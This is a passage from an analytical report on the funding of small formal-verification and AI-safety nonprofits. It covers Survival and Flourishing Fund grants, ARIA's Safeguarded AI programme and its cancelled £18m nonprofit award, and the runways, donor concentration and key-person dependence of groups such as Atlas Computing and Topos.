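The Future of Life Institute also funded both 2023 rounds, and SFF didn't divide the first round's grants between it and Tallinn. But the $69,000 for Topos was a speculation grant, and Tallinn pays for those. Lightspeed Grants was a separate process with its own evaluators, but SFF announced both sets of results together at Tallinn's request. Lightspeed awarded ALTER's money in two instalments, the first of $316,900. SFF's published total for 2024 omits Atlas's $795,000, so the 2024 shares are based on a total that includes it. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* also lists an undated $50,000 grant to Topos from the programme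 that began in 2022, and the 2023 figures may already include that grant.

Several recipients were hard to classify:

- The table counts ALTER in 2023, when its grant supported Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research. It omits ALTER's $82,000 from 2025, because CORAL had its own recommendation by then and ALTER worked mainly on policy.
- Basis Research Institute received recommendations of $126,000 in early 2023 and $296,000 in 2024. It builds software for reasoning under uncertainty, but formal verification isn't one of its main activities.
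- Tegmark's group at MIT belongs to a university.
- Earendil, Atlas's hardware spin-off, received its money in a separate $4.1 million round, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes. That round had more to do with enforcing rules than with proving software correct.

Counting ALTER, Basis and the MIT group would raise the field's share to 0.9% and 6.6% in the two rounds of 2023, 6.3% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. With or without them, formal methods was a small part of what SFF supported in those years. The Beneficial AI Foundation, GLAIVE and Coherence Research do not appear in SFF's published lists for 2023 to 2025, but SFF lists only "most" of its recommendations.

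The amount SFF recommends can depend heavily on a few evaluators, as it did for Topos. In late 2023, the panel recommended $4,000 for Topos. A year later, a different panel recommended $213,000. By then SFF had divided its evaluators into a main track of six people and two tracks of three, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. The whole $213,000 came from the freedom track. In 2025, that track supplied $211,000 of Topos's $220,000. Two of its three members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years, and the third was anonymous each time.

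Some of the other nine evaluators may also have valued Topos but found, as with Tom and the policy institute, that a colleague had already given it enough. There is some evidence, however, that their interest was limited. SFF calculated what the 2024 evaluators would have done with a larger budget and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). An extra $5 million would have brought Topos nothing, and an extra $10 million would have brought it $70,000. A simulated evaluator that SFF created to average everyone's figures gave Topos nothing in 2024 and $2,000 in 2025. Topos's steady income in those two years therefore probably reflects the consistent opinion of two or three people.

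CORAL had broader support in 2025. It received $47,000 from the main track, $71,000 from the freedom track and $22,000 from the simulated average. Its total was smaller than Topos's, but the funding may be safer because it is less likely to disappear if CORAL loses any one evaluator's support.

### The 2026 rounds

SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, its largest published estimate. The main round, which had three tracks, accounted for $14–28 million of this. Applications closed on 22 April, and speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count towards the round. SFF planned to announce the results in September and pay before the end of the year.

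The rest was for three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers research on improving human bodies and minds. Each had its own evaluators and $2–4 million. Applications closed between 10 June and 8 July, with results due by the end of November and payment by the end of March 2027. SFF created these rounds to reach organisations that its earlier rounds had not supported, but formal methods work doesn't clearly fit any of the themes. A nonprofit that verifies software therefore had to compete in the main round, against policy groups, biosecurity projects and other AI safety organisations.

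Atlas's $2,776,000 is between a tenth and a fifth of the expected main round, though its actual share may be lower because SFF often gives more than it forecasts. In 2024, SFF expected to distribute $5–15 million, and the total reached $19.86 million. In 2025, it expected to distribute $10–20 million, and the total reached $34.92 million.

The recommendation is only weak evidence that SFF has become more favorable to formal methods. Atlas had changed its strategy by the time it applied, and an evaluator could have liked the new plan without caring about proofs.

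### What this money does for a small group

SFF funds groups early. Atlas's speculation grants were on their way within five months of its start, before any panel had evaluated the group. Few foundations would commit so much to a new group so quickly.

SFF funding also comes with few conditions. SFF describes nearly all its recommendations as "general support", so a group can spend the money on salaries, rent or a change of plan. A grant for one specified tool, by contrast, can't easily pay for the months a group spends discovering that it should build something else. By default, recipients must release what they produce under open licences, which would trouble a start-up but matters little to a nonprofit that planned to publish its tools anyway.

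Renewal is much less certain. SFF tells applicants that past funding doesn't guarantee more, that they must submit a new application each time, and that new evaluators may see their work differently. Six months or more can pass between applying and hearing the result. A director who hires an engineer with one award therefore has to decide whether to keep that person before knowing about the next. How much this matters depends on the group's other funding. CORAL's $140,000 award was about a third of what it had reported spending in a year. The Topos Institute names six major donors and ten sources of grants, so it could continue without SFF's support, though Tallinn is also first on its list of donors.

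Many people share in the judgement, but most of the money comes from Tallinn. He supplied every dollar in the table before 2026, and 84% of the table's total. He also decides how far to trust each evaluator and how much to refill the speculators' budgets, and he and SFF's advisers choose the speculators together. SFF presents the S-Process as a way for philanthropists to delegate decisions to advisers they trust, and it does that well. But if Tallinn gave less, every group that relies on SFF would be affected at the same time, however highly the evaluators rated its work.

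In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million of grants in 2024. He had promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. With ether's lowest price at $2,100, that came to $42 million. Recipients could calculate this minimum themselves, but it depended on a volatile price. The five-year pledge ended with 2024. Tallinn said that he would keep giving and promised at least $10 million for SFF's 2025 round, which then recommended more than three times as much.

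Tallinn and SFF both want recipients to find other donors. In 2025, Tallinn described an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". He almost certainly meant the matching pledges that SFF introduced that year. Under a pledge, Tallinn pays only to match money the group raises elsewhere, at a rate the group chooses. The algorithm favours applicants who accept part of their award this way. SFF hopes the pledges will bring in new donors and make groups more independent.

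Matching pledges made up 28% of the money recommended in 2025, but they have played little part in funding formal methods. Topos had to raise $20,000 by the end of September 2026 to claim the same amount from Tallinn, and CORAL had no pledge. A more direct remedy would be for other rich donors to use the S-Process. SFF has been developing the software for wider use, and in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discusses plans for a better platform with Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants. Moskovitz's share of the Atlas recommendation shows that a second large donor can already matter. SFF named Tallinn as the only funder when it invited applications for 2026.

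## What do ARIA contracts pay for, and what happened when ARIA changed its plan?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for work towards its own goal, which it can change, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly lets groups decide how to spend its money. Small groups accept ARIA's terms partly because the sums are large. Under its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA planned to give a single nonprofit £18m, more than ten times what Atlas Computing had raised by April 2026. ARIA cancelled the award shortly before bids were due.

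### What ARIA asks for in return

Some of ARIA's awards are legally a kind of grant, though people usually call them contracts. Under ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, the teams that build software sign research funding agreements. Only the red team, which tries to break the software, gets a service contract, with deliverables, acceptance criteria and payments tied to milestones. Both differ from an SFF grant in how much say the funder has before and during the work.

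ARIA begins with a call for proposals, which sets out the problem, the budget, the deadline and roughly how many teams ARIA expects to fund. Applicants propose projects within that scope. Reviewers inside and outside ARIA comment on the proposals, and the programme director chooses among them. Directors have to justify their choices internally, but because they are assembling a set of projects, they can turn down a good proposal if another team would do similar work. An applicant to ARIA has to convince the director, whereas at SFF one enthusiastic evaluator out of a dozen can secure a grant.

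The director and the successful applicant then agree on activities, milestones and a budget, usually within about four weeks. The funding terms are fixed, and ARIA said in its 2026 call that it would not negotiate them. ARIA pays all of a project's eligible costs, so a small group doesn't have to find matching money. It normally expects more than half of the spending and staff time to be in the UK, but it allows exceptions. People at institutions in Israel, Italy and Estonia have led theory projects.

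The rules on intellectual property vary with what ARIA wants to happen to the results:

- For the programme's general tools, the default is open-source or permissive licensing, so that anyone can build on them.
- For the £18m award, ARIA set no rule and asked bidders to propose one, since an open release of the resulting AI models might have been dangerous.
- In the cybersecurity projects, teams own the software they build but must publish all specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps towards selling or deploying its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or make the team release the software openly.

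The 12-month rule could apply to a small team that verifies something useful but can't afford to get anyone to adopt it, though the public would still get the software.

The most important conditions for planning are those that let ARIA stop. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2m for the platform, the software in which people and AI agents would write models and proofs. Those projects were to last 27 to 30 months, but ARIA would decide after 12 months whether to continue them. A group that won one could therefore responsibly promise an engineer a job for only one year. The cybersecurity teams need ARIA to approve a new target every eight weeks.

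Outsiders can track ARIA's spending more easily than that of most donors in this field. ARIA publishes quarterly data giving the supplier, length and value of contracts and grants above £25,000, as in its list for July to September 2025 (ARIA, 2025). A gift through a donor-advised fund leaves no comparable public record.

### Where small organisations got in

The table lists the programme's main calls by subject because ARIA reused its Technical Area numbers when it changed the plan. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2025 and now means applications.

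| Call | Money on offer | Awards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Unclear | 22 projects | Seven closed, 15 active |
| Platform | £14.2m | Three to six planned | Work due to end in 2027 |
| Sociotechnical integration | Unclear | Six projects | Present status unclear |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1m | Up to five planned | Teams prepared bids for the second phase |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18m | One planned | Cancelled in 2025 |
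| Applications, second phase | Unclear | None | Dropped before it opened |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | Eight projects | Projects share £22m; call still open for later bids |

Theory was the easiest work for small groups to get ARIA to fund, because a mathematician needs little equipment and no large organisation, and ARIA was willing to fund ideas far from any product. Six of the awards went to recipients outside universities: Topos Research UK, GLAIVE, ALTER, the independent researchers David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, and the company Hashberg.

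By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked seven of the 22 projects as closed, including those of ALTER and GLAIVE. It gives no end dates or reasons, so it is unclear whether those two ended on schedule. Three of the six projects outside universities had closed, compared with four of the 16 inside them. That difference could easily be chance, because if the seven closures had fallen at random, at least three would have been among those six projects about 27% of the time. Closure also did not mean that ARIA had lost faith in the people involved, since Jade Master, who led GLAIVE's project, later won more ARIA funding at Coherence Research.

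Small nonprofits also did well in ARIA's sociotechnical call, which covered law, public deliberation and governance. Of the six projects ARIA lists, universities lead two, and the Institute for Law & AI, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Centre for Future Generations and the AI & Democracy Foundation lead the other four. The nonprofits' projects include work on AI that follows the law and on ways for the public to help decide what a safety specification should require. None of the four groups mainly does formal verification.

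The platform awards were much larger. If ARIA divided the £14.2m evenly among three to six teams, each would get between £2.4m and £4.7m. It is unclear whether a small nonprofit leads any of the teams.

### An £18m award for one nonprofit

In the original design of Safeguarded AI, one organisation would do all the machine learning. It would further train powerful general models for the jobs the gatekeeper needed, including writing world models and training controllers with guarantees. ARIA wanted to answer a common objection to guaranteed safe AI, which is that even if people could specify safety in the real world, training a system that provably met the specification would cost too much to compete.

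ARIA's April 2025 call barred companies and universities from hosting this work. Success would have produced AI that someone could misuse, and ARIA didn't expect either kind of institution to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company or a university could still take part by creating an affiliated nonprofit with a separate board. The host organisation had to be in the UK and have excellent computer security and a board whose only mission was to ensure its technology served humanity at large.

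Few small nonprofits could have applied in their existing form, so ARIA tried to get new ones started. It first invited expressions of interest from individuals who might join a founding team, and it promoted the award in its newsletter. Its spending plans for 2025 included £25,000 for a report on how to organise a body that develops artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas).

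The competition had two phases. In the first, ARIA planned to pay up to five teams, each with one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months preparing a bid. The budget was £1m, or £200,000 a team if it chose five. Teams could spend the money on lawyers and accountants to set up their organisation, which ARIA's usual rules may not allow. They could also meet at least twice with Dalrymple and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. Teams that missed the April deadline could send a shorter proposal until 17 August for a chance at a meeting, but they could not get funding.

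The second call opened on 25 June 2025, with bids due on 1 October. By then ARIA had funded "a handful" of first-phase teams, but anyone eligible could apply. Bids had to be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to ten pages on the research and up to 40 on the organisation: its legal form, how it would choose and replace board members, how it would stay a nonprofit, and how it would prevent its inventions from passing to a company later.

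Bidders also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6m if ARIA made the award. That is more than twice what Atlas had raised in two years, and a new team had to find these funders before it had an organisation. ARIA also hoped for letters from people who would join if the bid won. A serious bid therefore constrained the plans of donors and possible employees as well as the bidders.

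ARIA warned in the April call that the bar would be high and that it might fund no team. It also asked bidders to predict how their measures of progress would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. So ARIA already knew that general models might catch up with the research it planned to fund.

### Why ARIA cancelled it

Dalrymple gave his account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) on 28 November 2025, about eight weeks after the deadline. Shortly before bids were due, he mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could stop so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

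His reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the new nonprofit was meant to develop, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had assumed when he designed the programme. He preferred to spend the money on tools that any capable model could use.

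His forecast about proofs has held up well, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on VeriContest showed a year later. We have less evidence about the other jobs, such as training a power grid controller with a guarantee, and we can infer little about them from competition programming problems.

ARIA's decision is easier to defend than its timing. If every leading model of the past year had beaten expectations, some of that evidence was already available when ARIA opened the second call in June. Stopping then would have saved the bidders a summer's work. Dalrymple's account suggests that nobody at ARIA was comparing the value of the award with the cost of the competition until the question came up by chance in a conversation.

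A rough estimate of the work lost by the first-phase teams is one and a half to three person-years, based on five teams of one or two people working for three and a half months. ARIA had budgeted up to £1m for that work. Most of it must have been complete by the October deadline, because the first-phase projects were due to finish at about that time. Teams that bid without first-phase funding received no such payment. Outside funders had promised £3.6m on the condition that ARIA made its award, so without the award they had no obligation to pay.

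It is unclear who the bidders were or what became of them. Some may have started organisations anyway, since they had a plan, potential staff and donors who had at least considered funding them. Their answers about governance could also help people outside the programme who want to stop a nonprofit AI laboratory from turning into a company. ARIA had allowed applicants to publish these answers, and had kept the right to share the general ideas with other applicants.

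The cancellation also left gaps in the rest of the plan. The new nonprofit was to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintaining its code in August or September 2027. In her May 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann, who by then had replaced Dalrymple as director, listed the maintenance, documentation and governance of the tools among the unsettled questions. A nonprofit might do this work well, so ARIA may still need an organisation for it, though a much smaller one.

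### How the rest of the programme changed

In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. Their shared aim was still the gatekeeper, which *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025) describes as a mathematical box for a powerful genie. By the time about 60 people met in Edinburgh fourteen weeks later, the plan had changed. Baez reported on Azimuth that all but a few of the theory teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted.

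Until then, David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was responsible for combining all the teams' formalisms into one. The narrower plan kept his own framework, DOTS, and some example applications, including Master's Petri nets. It also kept a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory, which Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology and Owen Lynch were to help build.

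Teams that were cut off from the main project usually kept their funding. Fifteen theory projects were still active in September 2026, far more than the few that Baez described as part of the main project. When ARIA later announced the change of director, it said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. That is hard to reconcile with Baez's report that most teams could now do as they liked, unless their formal objectives were broad enough to allow it. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for errors, so he may have overstated how much changed.

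Researchers can find a funded project with no obligations very pleasant, but its end can leave them in difficulty. A team whose formalism is part of the toolkit has a reason to ask ARIA for more funding, while a team working separately has to persuade a new funder that its mathematics is useful. In February 2025, Baez wrote on The n-Category Café that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". People who changed fields for that reason are especially vulnerable when funders' priorities change.

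Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over, which eased the transition. But the programme was built on Dalrymple's proposal, and it may have lost its strongest advocate because his views have changed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he explains why he has lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe to 5% and why he now looks to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, for a route to aligned AI.

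ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications work. It had planned to choose two to four fields in July 2026 and to have products or real pilots in use by the end of 2027. The aim was to show that people could benefit from powerful AI through a verified system, without general access to the AI itself. ARIA concluded that the plan had assumed dangerous models would stay out of public hands, and that progress had proved this assumption wrong.

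First-phase application projects could run to completion, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. HASH is still working with industrial partners. A smaller organisation that had done the same preparation for a second phase might have been unable to continue the work.

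Ammann's thesis gave a second reason for the new direction. Dalrymple had hoped a successful demonstration would help bring about an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that such an agreement was now unlikely in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient to AI that people would deploy anyway.

The programme's budget stayed at £59m. ARIA moved the £18m to tooling, which was fully funded by May 2026. ARIA's list of past calls shows no new competition for tooling after the cancellation, so the money probably went to teams that ARIA already funded or approached directly. If so, the people who had spent the summer bidding for the money could not compete for it once it moved to tooling.

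### The cybersecurity call

In his November interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as the programme's first convincing demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is making attackers more capable. By May 2026, ARIA had expanded the firewall idea into a £20m call for several teams, offering each "blue team" between £2.5m and £3.5m to build security-critical software and prove that it has the properties that matter.

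One of ARIA's examples is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The same SSH software runs on millions of machines, and a bug in it can give an attacker full control of a machine. A team might begin with the code that reads incoming data and checks who is logging in. It would have to prove that no sequence of bytes a stranger sends to the server can give them access. Later it could extend the proof to more of the protocol, and perhaps finish with a complete replacement for today's SSH servers.

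The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, then the red team attacks for a week. Since a valid proof rules out ordinary bugs in what it covers, the red team looks for gaps in the specification and false assumptions about the surrounding system. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees with ARIA on its next target.

ARIA expected a typical team to have two to four people, which suits a small nonprofit. Computing could cost up to £200,000 a cycle on average. The schedule has room for seven cycles, so the total could reach £1.4m, about half of a typical award.

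In other ways, the call fits these groups badly. ARIA cites a report by Atlas on AI-assisted tools as part of the work on cheaper verification, but the call excluded projects whose main product is a tool. Atlas's Specification IDE, CatColab and CORAL's theorems would not have qualified. Teams also needed a believable plan for getting their software into use. Of the small nonprofits, the Beneficial AI Foundation, which verifies Signal's protocol and code, does the work closest to what the call funds. But it is American, so it would have had to move much of a project to the UK or justify an exception.

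ARIA had planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. It has since announced eight cybersecurity projects that share £22m, an average of £2.75m each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is unclear how many of the eight are led by nonprofits. The call was open to companies and universities as well as nonprofits, whereas ARIA had reserved the £18m award for a nonprofit.

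The call remains open. In May, ARIA expected to review later bids about once a month, but by September it had changed to quarterly reviews, with a cut-off on 31 October and answers due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA may make no awards in a given quarter or close the call early. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts in January 2027 has time for only five cycles. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

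### The case for changing course quickly

ARIA exists to make bets that other public funders would avoid, and it lets its directors change them "before the picture is complete", in Dalrymple's words. Public funders often keep paying for a research plan after the reasons for it have gone, because nobody wants to admit it or disappoint the people involved. If ARIA had stuck to its timetable, it might have chosen a winner in late 2025 and realised the mistake some months later. By then a new nonprofit would have hired staff, some of whom would have moved to Britain for the job, so it was far kinder to cancel before the award.

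That is a good argument for cancelling, and it would have been just as good in June. The agency lost little by waiting, since it kept the £18m and could spend it elsewhere in the programme, but bidders couldn't recover the months they had put into their bids. A large university can absorb a failed bid because it makes many, while two people who have put off other work to found an organisation may only manage one.

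Small groups that already had ARIA money fared better after the changes than those hoping for it. ARIA let the first-phase application projects finish and considered extending a few, but it dropped the next stage, the funding a group would naturally consider when deciding whether to hire.

Applicants risked much less in the cybersecurity call. A blue-team bid was limited to five pages instead of 50 and needed no outside money, and ARIA was to answer within a month of the deadline. If ARIA had cancelled that competition at the last minute, most bidders would have lost a few weeks. The uncertainty now comes after the award, when a team has salaries to pay and ARIA can change the team's target every eight weeks.

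## How close are these groups to running out of money or people?

A group that loses a grant can carry on for a while if it has savings, other donors and the freedom to move money between projects, and if its key people stay. Four measures cover these points:

- Runway is the number of months a group can go on spending at its present rate with the money it holds.
- Donor concentration is the share of income that comes from the largest donors.
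- The restricted share is the part of its income that a group may spend only on a purpose the donor has chosen.
- Dependence on key people is how much of the work would stop if one or two of them left.

The first three can be found in the groups' accounts. There is no standard figure for the fourth, and the best evidence for it is who leads the projects and who is named in the grants.

### Atlas Computing's runway

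In April 2026, Atlas had $167,107 in its public ledger and had paid out $1,902,970 over about 24 months. That is an average of $79,290 a month, so the runway was

$167,107 ÷ $79,290 ≈ 2.1 months

Open Collective, the site that hosts the ledger, also listed an "estimated annual budget" of $422,537 for Atlas, which is an estimate of income. Open Collective's *Transparent Budget* explains that the estimate adds up the past year's one-time gifts and a year's worth of any active subscriptions. Nobody had taken out either of the monthly subscriptions Atlas offered, so the figure is roughly what Atlas received in the previous 12 months. Atlas's money would last 4.7 months only if it spent at the same rate, $35,211 a month.

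The estimate is more useful as a record of fundraising. Atlas had raised $2,070,077 in total, so it must have raised about $1.65 million in the first year and only $0.42 million in the second. At least $300,000 of the second year's money came from earlier donors, because new donors and all the small unnamed donors together gave no more than about $116,000.

At the past year's average rate of spending, Atlas's balance of $167,107 would have lasted at most 7.9 months. Atlas took in $422,537 in the year from April 2025, so it must have spent at least $255,430, or $21,286 a month, and more if it started the year with savings. Spending may have fallen towards the end of that year. The latest entries include $11,000 for contractors in March 2026, and at that monthly rate, with no other spending, the balance would have lasted 15 months. But Atlas was also planning a conference and trying to hire.

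These results assume that the ledger covers all of Atlas's money, which it may not. Atlas has had its own charitable status since 2025, so it can hold money outside its fiscal host's accounts, and some of the payments in the ledger may be transfers to itself. If $300,000 of those payments had gone to Atlas's own account and stayed there, it would have had $467,107 in hand and average spending of $66,790 a month, a runway of seven months instead of two. A tax return covering the whole organisation would show whether Atlas holds money outside the ledger.

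The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendation of $2,776,000 would cover another 35 months of Atlas's spending at the old average rate. If Atlas kept up that spending and also hired seven strategists at the top salary, the new money and the April balance together would last about 15 months. Convergent Research is to receive the money on Atlas's behalf, so it may never appear in the ledger.

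### The other groups' accounts

Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which auditors signed in May 2026, give separate figures for its American and British arms. The Beneficial AI Foundation's figures come from Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, a directory page based on tax filings. CORAL has no separate public accounts, but ALTER reported in mid-2026 how long its funding would last.

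| Group | Date of figures | Money in hand | Yearly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing | April 2026 | $167,107 | $951,485 (two-year average) | 2.1 months |
| Topos Institute (US) | September 2025 | $929,501 | $1,921,683 | 5.8 months |
| Topos Research UK | September 2025 | $80,533 | $630,615 | 1.5 months |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | 2024 | $720,808 (all assets) | $670,550 | 12.9 months |
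| CORAL | Mid-2026 | Unclear | Unclear | About 18 months |

Topos Research UK seems closest to running out of money, but it has more to rely on than its cash. Funders owed it another $99,254, which would extend its runway to 3.4 months. Its parent can also help, and the American arm apparently gave it $96,125 during the year. Without that gift, its surplus of $123,951 would have been about $28,000. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history TOPOS RESEARCH UK*, the British charity does not have to file anything until ten months after its first financial period, so its parent's accounts are the best guide for now.

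Topos also had signed awards worth $2,364,354, almost a year of spending, that it expected to collect over the following two years. That was more than three times as much as a year earlier. Accountants don't count such money as income until the group has met the conditions, usually by doing the work. On many of its government contracts, Topos pays its researchers before claiming the cost back, so it needs savings even when its contracts are secure. The auditors had to consider whether Topos could keep operating for another year, and they reported no substantial doubt.

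Tax filings show that Topos Institute's spending has grown faster than its net assets (what would remain after it had paid its debts). In 2021 its net assets were $435,000, enough to cover nearly eight months of spending. By September 2025 they had reached $1.2 million, but that was enough for only six months.

The official restricted share can understate how much of a group's income is tied to particular work. In the year to September 2025, $319,043 of Topos's income, or 12%, counted as restricted by the donor. Government grants and contracts, which made up another 65%, also pay for agreed work, so 77% of its income was tied. Topos could decide for itself how to use the remaining $630,000 or so, about a quarter of what it spent. The true amount may be lower, because Topos records a restricted gift as unrestricted if it spends the money as the donor wished within the same year.

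Atlas probably had more freedom in how it spent its money. The largest entry in its ledger, 39% of the total, almost certainly came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as general support, while the $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences was for one tool, so between 14% and 61% of its income was restricted. Some of the April balance may also have been set aside for the FMxAI meeting in June.

Topos recently went from depending on one government to depending on two. US federal agencies supplied 53% of its income in the year to September 2024 and 34% the following year, although the dollar amount hardly fell. Other government money rose from almost nothing to about $840,000, or 31% of income. Most of it was probably British, and most likely from ARIA, because British agencies owed half of the grant money Topos was still due at the end of that year. If each country's government counts as one donor,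 Topos's income was as concentrated as if it came from three to five equal donors, depending on how many private donors shared the remaining third. The same calculation for Atlas, using the names in its ledger, gave 4.4.

The Beneficial AI Foundation took in $1,865,000 in 2023 and $125,000 in 2024, while its spending barely changed. It may have been living on a large gift meant to last, so the low income in 2024 doesn't by itself show that it was collapsing. At its 2024 rate of spending, its assets would have run out in early 2026. It was running a workshop and preparing Signal Shot that spring, so it must have raised more money or spent less. It could easily have cut back, because $360,000 of its 2024 spending was grants to other organisations. Without those grants, its assets would have covered 28 months.

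CORAL's date is less certain than one based on money already in the bank. One of its funders is ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme finishes at about the same time, so CORAL can't count on that programme for a renewal. ALTER, which pays Kosoy's salary, described its own funding to the end of 2028 as tentative because it still had to finalise some grants.

There is almost no data on how long the two Scottish-led groups can last. Company Record's *Glasgow Lab for AI Verification Ltd* lists GLAIVE as an active company limited by guarantee, formed in July 2024, with no accounts available. Companies of this type have no shareholders, and British nonprofits often use the form, so GLAIVE is more likely to be a nonprofit than the phrase "spin-off company" suggested. Coherence Research's only known income is £279,000 from ARIA. That is about £70,000 for each of its four team members before it pays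 its contractors, which would cover little more than a year of full-time work. It is unclear whether the £279,000 includes ARIA's extension to November 2027.

### How much safer is a group with two funders?

A second funder helps most if it is likely to keep paying when the first stops. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

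Now suppose that half of each funder's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a market crash. In any year there is a 10% chance of a crash, which makes both funders stop. In a year without one, each has a separate one-in-nine chance of stopping. Each funder's total risk is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the chance of losing both is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

| Number of funders | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with a shared cause |
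|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any such cause. A second funder still lowers the risk, but a third lowers it almost no further, because no number of funders can bring it below the 10% chance of the crash. A group therefore gains much less from a fourth donor in the same circle than from a first donor outside that circle.

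The small groups' funders have at least three things in common that could make them stop together.

Money from different funders can come from the same person. Jaan Tallinn's gifts can reach a group through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and through a donor-advised fund that doesn't name him. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, so a group that lists both organisations as funders may partly be counting him twice. FTX is the worst example so far of a single fortune being lost. When the exchange collapsed, ALTER lost a possible source of future grants and returned most of the grant it already had.

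Advisers overlap too. Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's programme, can also approve speculation grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Topos and CORAL have received money from both funders. Nobody has shown that he approved either group's grants at the fund, but a researcher who failed to convince him would have started at a disadvantage with both. Blake Borgeson, who paid for part of the grants to Atlas's hardware spin-off, was a director of Topos in 2024. Such links are normal in a field this small and help money reach good people quickly, but they also let one person's change of mind spread quickly among funders.

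Having several funders gives less protection against the third shared cause. ARIA cancelled its £18m award because Dalrymple came to believe that general AI models would soon do much of the work. Any other funder can read the same benchmark results and independently draw the same conclusion about a specification tool or a proof-writing project. Donors who found verification promising because AI was improving are likely to watch that progress closely, so they are likely to reconsider at about the same time.

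Topos is better protected than Atlas here, although the two scored about the same on concentration, because its sources of funding are largely independent of each other. A budget dispute in Washington has little to do with ARIA's research plans, and neither has much to do with the price of ether, on which Tallinn based his minimum giving. Much of Topos's work is outside AI safety, so it can also appeal to funders who have no opinion on the subject.

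That protection is expensive. Management and general costs took 35% of Topos's spending in the year to September 2025. It paid $86,580 for accounting and $81,546 for legal work, together more than its chief executive's salary the year before. Working in two countries also adds a second audit. Some contracts reimburse part of these costs, and Topos would have had some of the costs even with a single donor. Still, a group of three people could not afford them. For a group of Atlas's early size, one generous donor and a year's savings may be safer than five small grants, each with its own application, budget and report.

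Savings also protect a group whether its funders stop giving for shared or separate reasons. In the example above, a group with enough savings to last a year would have time to look for new donors after losing both funders. Adding a third funder from the same circle would reduce the risk by one percentage point.

### Losing people

Atlas depends heavily on Miyazono, who in February 2026 was recruiting and raising money while also working for Convergent Research. His chief of staff had taken over urgent but less important tasks, which gave him more time, but a new director would have needed months to rebuild his contacts among funders and researchers. In April, the ledger showed enough money for about two months of average spending.

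Restricted grants can make this kind of dependence worse. Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham* describes the specification tool as a project that Windham, Atlas's chief technology officer, would carry out with Miyazono. Windham had helped lead software development on a successful DARPA project, so his experience was part of what the funder was paying for. If someone like that leaves, the group loses the skill and can't simply move the money to work its remaining staff do well. Atlas hired Jason Gross for the same grant, and he left before it ended. It is unclear whether Windham is still there. Open Collective's team list for April 2026 includes only the chief of staff and Alexandre Rademaker, but it also omits Miyazono, so Windham's absence from it doesn't show that he has left.

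Topos could more easily replace a leader. Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990* reports 19 employees during 2023 and a board of five, four of them independent, that could look for a new chief executive. Its individual projects are more vulnerable to departures than the institute is. Four people from Topos are developing a theory of systems for ARIA, and few mathematicians elsewhere could take over the half-finished framework. Kosoy's research agenda at CORAL and Jade Master's work on Petri nets at Coherence Research would be similarly hard for others to take over.

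Max Tegmark is the Beneficial AI Foundation's best-known advocate, but outside collaborators do some of the technical work on Signal Shot. If he left, fundraising and recruitment would probably suffer first, while the proofs could continue for a time.

### Can closing be a success?

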